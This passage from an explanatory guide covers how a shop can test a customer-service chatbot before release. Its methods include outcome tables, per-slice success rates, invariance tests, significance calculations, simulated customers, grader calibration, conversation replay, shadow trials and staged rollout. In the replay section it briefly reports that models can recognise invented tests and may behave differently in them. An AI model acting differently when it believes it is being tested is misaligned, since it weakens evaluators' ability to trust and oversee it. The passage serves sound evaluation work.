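A shop can run the same kind of check on its own simulator. It could instruct some simulated customers to thank the agent for a refund that never arrives, then see whether the realism score falls. If it doesn't, a high score is little evidence that the simulated customers would react to a missing refund.

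## What would an adequate test before deployment contain?

An adequate test covers every kind of language customers use, checks what the bot does as well as what it writes, and reports results separately for each kind of message. A bot that passes is ready for a small release that staff watch closely, because some failures appear only with real customers.

Suppose the shop from the double-charge example wants to replace its old bot with a tool-using agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and transfer customers to staff. The shop receives 100,000 messages a month. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

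### What counts as a good outcome?

The shop first has to write down, for each test message, which action the bot should take, which facts it should give, what tone suits the customer, and whether a person should take over.

| Message | Action | Facts | Tone | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wow, two payments for one order. Great system you've got there." | Find and refund the duplicate | The amount, and when it will arrive | A short apology | Not needed |
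| "THIRD time I'm writing. You took my money TWICE." | Refund the duplicate, find the earlier messages | What happened to those messages | Acknowledge the wait | Offer it |
| "Awful month. I've still got 30 days to return this, right?" | No refund | The limit is 14 days | Sympathy, without agreeing | If the customer asks |
| "heater smells of burning lol can i get a refund" | Start the refund | Switch it off and unplug it | Calm and direct | At once |

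The bot passes a case only if all four parts are right, so a kind apology can't make up for a missing refund.

Keeta, a food delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, uses a similar rule in its test of 559 simulated cases (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *CARE*). The agent passes a case if it takes every required step, does nothing the rules forbid, and leaves the order in the right state. In one type of case, an order is marked as delivered but the customer says it didn't arrive. The agent has to check the record before answering, then follow the rules for disputed deliveries. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final state of the simulated records. A separate check covers wording and politeness.

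A test should count transfers separately, because a bot can make too many as well as too few. When Jiang and colleagues trained one version of their model on pairs of good and bad replies, it started handing customers over immediately and passed only 15.1% of the cases. It would have scored well on a test that counted every transfer as safe.

Transfers can also distort satisfaction scores. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a company can usually raise its bot's score by sending frustrated customers straight to staff, which leaves the bot with the easy cases. The shop should therefore include transferred customers in its results and have staff judge whether each transfer was necessary.

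### Why one average isn't enough

Suppose that 92% of the shop's messages are plain and the bot resolves 95% of them. The other 8% are sarcastic, slangy or upset, and it resolves 70% of those. The overall rate is

0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 70% = 93%.

That looks healthy, but the 8% of messages produce about a third of the failures (2,400 of 7,000 a month). The average can even rise while these customers get worse service:

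| Version | Plain messages | Sarcastic, slangy or upset | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 70% | 93.0% |
| Revised | 96% | 60% | 93.1% |

The shop should report each slice separately and set a minimum for each one before testing. A message can belong to several slices, such as one that is both slangy and angry.

A random sample of messages won't contain enough of the rarer kinds to measure how well the bot handles them. Among 500 random messages, only about 40 would be sarcastic, slangy or upset. If the bot resolved 28 of those, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%. With 400 such messages and the same share resolved, the range would narrow to about 65% to 74%. The shop can collect extra messages of the rarer kinds, then weight each kind's results by its share of real messages to estimate the overall rate.

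Averaging different kinds of failure causes the same problem. Keeta's rule for replacing a model averages the share of cases passed with the share of conversations free of faults. The latest version of the model passed 1.1 percentage points fewer cases than the previous one, but its share of faulty conversations was 2.1 points lower, so the combined score rose. That may be a sensible trade-off, but setting a separate minimum for each measure would make it visible.

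Nubank used separate scores to find a weakness that it could then fix. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested 29 configurations of its card agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, left fewer conversations incomplete than the GPT-5.2 agent then in use, but it failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. Nubank revised the instructions to reduce those failures before trying the model with customers.

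The test should also run each case more than once, because a single run can mislead. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a customer support agent at PayPal with simulated customers who were impatient, analytical, aggressive or anxious. The agent passed 17 of 19 conversations, and both failures came when an impatient or aggressive customer asked for recent transactions. In 16 further runs, it completed that task every time for the impatient customer, so the first results alone were weak evidence that it handles impatient customers badly.

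The agent had also passed a task about refund eligibility with all four customers. On repeated runs, it succeeded 14 or 15 times out of 16, which gives it only a 23% to 50% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A language model scored the first conversations for quality, while the repeats counted only whether the agent reached the goal. Even allowing for this difference, one pass or failure for each combination of task and customer is too little to support a claim about impatient customers.

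### When should the outcome change?

Some changes of wording should make no difference to what the bot does, and others should make a large one. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built both ideas into CheckList, a method for testing language systems that borrows from software engineering. It has three kinds of test, shown here with examples from the shop:

| Kind of test | Example | Expected result |
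|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | "Please refund the second payment on order 4471." | A refund |
| Invariance: a change that shouldn't matter | "Refund the second payment on 4471, you useless robot." | The same refund |
| Directional: a change that should matter in a known way | "The heater stopped working" becomes "The heater stopped working and smells of burning." | Safety advice and a transfer |

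An invariance test works like the paired rewrite tests of the email assistants. It should compare actions and facts, not the exact wording of the reply.

The shop needs both invariance and directional tests. A bot that ignores everything except the order number could pass every test with a rude customer and still miss the burning heater. If the bot instead transfers anyone who sounds upset, it would catch more dangers but fail the rude-customer tests. The danger tests also need harmless messages with similar wording, such as "this heater is fire, can I order another", where "fire" means excellent.

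Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test sentiment tools sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon in 2019. Replacing one place name with another changed 7% to 21% of the judgements. When they added an insult such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, Google's tool rated the tweet as more positive 35% of the time. All three tools misjudged at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Today's models are far better, but the method is still useful.

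Much of that value may come from having a list of things to test. In one study, 18 people with experience of language software each had two hours to find faults in a model. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults worth fixing. Those with a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation, found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating examples found 6.2. The participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study doesn't measure how much the other two kinds add. A shop's list could include sarcasm, new slang, indirect requests, anger and danger.

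A recent enterprise version comes from the software company ServiceNow. In January 2026, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from requests. They made small changes to spelling, spacing, punctuation, capitals, phrasing or tone. A language model then judged whether each change altered the content of the output and, if so, whether the quality changed too. The score is

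1 − (share of outputs with changed content × share of those with changed quality).

If content changes in 50 of 100 cases and quality changes in 15 of those 50, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 points.

As a baseline, the researchers also ran each prompt twice without changing it. The average score was 94.3 for identical prompts and 85.5 for prompts with small edits, a drop of 8.8 points. The score also falls when an edit improves an answer, so the drop doesn't mean that 8.8% more answers became worse. The published average combines edits to tone, spacing and spelling, so it is weak evidence about angry customers in particular.

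Comparing each model's score with its score on identical prompts can change which model looks best. Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, scored 92.5 on the edited prompts and GPT-5.2 scored 90.7. But on identical prompts Ministral scored 98.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 93.3, so the edits lowered Ministral's score by 5.8 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.6. The shop should likewise run its original messages twice before attributing every difference to the wording.

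Moving parts of the prompt around produced the largest average loss in the study, 18 points. Customers can't do this, but a company does it whenever it reorganises the bot's instructions, so each reorganisation is a reason to repeat the whole test.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the shop has 400 plain requests and an angry, sarcastic or slangy rewrite of each, after checking that the rewrites keep the original meaning. The bot handles them as follows:

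| | Rewrite succeeds | Rewrite fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original succeeds** | 350 | 30 |
| **Original fails** | 10 | 10 |

Rewording broke 30 requests and repaired 10, so the success rate fell from 95% to 90%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily explain a loss of 5 points. It ignores the 360 pairs in which both versions had the same outcome. If wording made no difference, each of the other 40 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 is

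p = 2 × [C(40, 30) + C(40, 31) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from 40. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The true loss is probably between 2 and 8 points.

This loss is much smaller than the 25-point gap between plain messages and other messages in the shop's traffic. The paired test changes only the wording, so much of the gap may come from the harder problems that upset customers often have. The rewrites may also be milder than what customers send, so somebody should compare the two.

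The calculation assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. Ten rewrites of each of 40 requests would give much less information, because one difficult request could produce ten failures. Testing several kinds of language separately also requires a stricter threshold. With five kinds, using p < 0.01 instead of p < 0.05 cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from about 23% to 5%.

For rare but serious failures, the shop may see no errors at all. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of passing n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

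(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n.

A bot that handles 300 dangerous messages without a miss may still miss about 1% of them in use. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000 messages without a miss. The messages must vary, because 300 versions of the burning heater message would mostly test whether the bot recognises burning heaters.

The set of harmless test messages needs to be even larger, because so few real messages involve danger. If the model raised no false alarms on 300 harmless messages, its true false alarm rate could still be 1%, or about 1,000 false alerts a month.

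### Where should the test messages come from?

The shop has four main sources, and none is sufficient alone.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that staff invent | Limited, because staff know what the bot expects | Good for dangers and policy traps | No customer data | Slow to write |
| Model rewrites and simulated customers | Varies, often too polite and wordy | Any style, in large numbers | Low risk if the examples contain no customer data | Cheap, but people must check them |
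| Old chats with human agents | Real problems and emotions, but customers may write differently to a bot | Good for common problems, poor for rare ones | High risk | Labelling takes staff time |
| Logs from a pilot | The closest to future use | Only what happened during the pilot | High risk | Labelling, plus harm to customers if the bot fails |

Simulated customers can differ greatly from real ones. At Nubank, customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations with the card delivery agent, but in only 22% of simulated ones. Alcobaça and colleagues still found the simulations useful for comparing versions of an agent. Among four versions that Nubank had already released, the simulator ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator ranked the best version last. Four versions are a small sample, and two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails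 AI, the company behind the better simulator.

Real messages contain names, addresses and payment details. Nubank removes or masks direct identifiers, redacts sensitive financial fields, and limits who can read the logs and for how long. For this kind of test, the shop should mask order numbers consistently but leave capitals, spelling and punctuation alone, because changing them could remove signs of anger needed for the test.

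A reasonable plan is to take most messages from old chats and rewrite some to create pairs. Staff can write messages about dangers that the chats don't cover, and a pilot can supply newer messages later. The shop should hide part of the set from anyone who adjusts the bot. Keeta, for example, doesn't train its model on the cases it uses for testing.

### Can the automated grader judge sarcastic conversations?

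A program can check whether the bot issued a refund, but judging tone usually takes a person or a language model. People can't read every test conversation, so the shop will probably rely on a model for most of them. The shop first needs to know how often that model judges tone correctly.

At Nubank, three analysts labelled each example and the majority decided the correct answer. The company then used software to improve the grader's instructions. On examples it hadn't used for this, the grader was right 73% to 89% of the time, depending on which of four questions it was answering. On the question about checking the customer's input, the grader was right 69% of the time with the first handwritten instructions, less than the 78% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. With the improved instructions it was right 89% of the time, but this test had only about 27 examples,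 so the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 96%.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence. With the improved instructions for another question, GPT-5 and o3 scored 0.95 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, but both could still be making the same mistakes.

A grader can also look accurate overall while hiding failures in one slice. Suppose people label 100 plain and 100 sarcastic conversations from the shop, and the automated grader then judges the same ones:

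| | Plain | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, according to people | 95 | 70 |
| Successes the grader wrongly failed | 1 | 3 |
| Failures the grader wrongly passed | 1 | 12 |
| Successes, according to the grader | 95 | 79 |
| Grader's accuracy | 98% | 85% |

The grader would be 97% accurate across all traffic if the rest of the shop's unusual messages resembled the sarcastic ones. But it understates the gap between the two slices as 16 points instead of 25 because, like the bot, it takes some sarcastic praise literally.

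The shop can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates in each slice. If the grader passes a share s of the real successes and a share f of the real failures, then

true success rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

For the sarcastic slice, s is 67/70 and f is 12/30, so the correction brings the reported 79% back to 70%. The estimate of f depends on only 30 failed conversations, so labelling more failures would make the correction more reliable. Labellers should see the account records, and more than one should judge each sarcastic message.

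### Replaying old conversations

Once the bot passes the prepared tests, the shop can test it on old customer conversations. The shop gives the bot a conversation up to a certain point and grades the reply it writes next.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the largest published test of this kind, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. After removing identifying details, OpenAI used the conversations to predict how often new models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, then measured the real rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were around tenfold.

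Replay also helps with the problem that models may recognise invented tests and behave differently. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real traffic.

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a shop with far fewer conversations will miss more. The method also replaces only one reply. If the old bot asked for an order number, the customer's next message answers that question, even if the new bot would have found the order itself. In early experiments, OpenAI saw no clear benefit from simulating more turns, but it was counting unwanted behaviour, while the shop needs to know whether the customer eventually gets the refund.

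Testing an agent that uses tools also requires the records as they stood when the customer wrote. If the shop has since refunded the second payment, a bot that checks today's account will correctly find nothing to refund and fail the test. The shop needs saved copies of the records, and it must stop the replay from issuing real refunds. For tests of coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, using the files from the time of the conversation and a collection of past tool results. When the simulator had this information, an automated judge could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

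Companies can also use replay to test routine updates. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* has to pass a replay before any update takes effect. When the bot can't resolve a conversation, the support staff who take over record what evidence it needed, and these records provide new test cases.

### Running the bot unseen beside human agents

In an unseen trial, the bot receives live messages at the same time as the staff and logs what it would have done, but only the staff reply. The bot can read the current records but can't change them. The trial exposes the bot to this week's slang and problems without letting its mistakes reach customers. If the bot flags a danger, the alert should still go to someone immediately.

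T-Tech uses a related method in which staff do see the suggestions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes each important step for a human operator to accept or correct. Operators accepted 92% of its proposed transfers and 85% of its proposals to close a chat, but only 51% of its messages to customers. A bot can therefore choose the next step well and still write replies that staff won't send.

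Operators sometimes reject suggestions that aren't wrong. The researchers examined samples from 9,370 rejected suggestions and attributed about 37% of rejections to operators' preferences or optional steps. The shop should therefore ask staff to record whether a reply was wrong or just not what they would have written. A busy operator may also approve a plausible reply without checking it. Hiding the bot's answer until the operator has replied avoids that, but takes more staff time.

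### Releasing the bot in stages

Nubank introduced each version of its card delivery agent to 1% of traffic before giving it more. For the shop, 1% would be about 1,000 messages a month, of which 80 would be sarcastic, slangy or upset. Those 80 would be enough to notice a severe problem, but not to tell a 70% success rate from 65%. At 5% of traffic, the shop would get 400 of these messages a month.

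The shop should decide when to stop before it starts. It could use rules like these:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The bot misses a danger or refunds the wrong customer | Stop at once and investigate |
| Success in any slice is clearly below its minimum at a planned check | Return to the previous version |
| More customers come back within 48 hours than with the old bot | Don't expand until staff know why |
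| Every slice meets its minimum at two planned checks | Increase the share of traffic |

If the shop tests for a difference between the new bot and the old one five times as the data come in, and stops the new bot the first time p < 0.05, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a bot that is no worse than the old one. It can reduce that chance by using a stricter threshold at the early checks, but a single serious error should trigger an investigation whatever the test results are.

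T-Tech applies its stopping rules separately to each group of customer problems. If a warning measure crosses its limit, the system stops acting alone on those problems and goes back to making suggestions for staff. Groups with too few examples stay at the suggestion stage. In a test with about 15,500 customers per group, this approach cut operators' active time by 39% compared with human service alone, with no significant change in the correctness of the outcome. The shop could switch off automatic replies about heaters in the same way. Doing so for sarcastic messages would be harder, because the shop would first have to detect them reliably.

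Keeta's results show why good scores on a prepared test aren't enough. Its model served part of the traffic and GPT-5.4 served the rest. After the first round of retraining, the share of faulty conversations in the prepared test fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, but live customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 8.0 points below. Few customers leave ratings, so some of that change may be due to chance. After four more rounds, the fault rate was 2.0% and satisfaction was 1.7 points above GPT-5.4's. Keeta requires a live comparison and a person's approval before a new version takes over, and it keeps the previous version ready.

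### Which failures appear only in live use?

Prepared tests can miss failures in the software they simulate. Nubank's simulated tools return realistic answers, but they don't test delays, lasting changes to records or the behaviour of the real systems behind them. The shop's refund tool might report success in every simulation, while the real payment company rejects some refunds an hour later. Requests to the language model can also fail temporarily, which is how Gupta and colleagues explain why one of Nubank's agents resolved slightly fewer cases without staff than its predecessor.

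Customers may also change their behaviour once the bot is live. OpenAI warns that old conversations may not match how people use a more capable model. If customers learn that the shop's bot gives vouchers to anyone who threatens a bad review, more will make that threat. Others may stop using the chat after one bad reply.

Other results take days to arrive, such as whether the refund reached the bank and whether the customer writes again or returns the next order. The shop should link each conversation to these later events and have staff read a sample from every slice, including conversations that the bot marked as resolved. When staff find a new failure, they can remove the customer's details and add the message to the test set, along with a plainly worded version of the same message.
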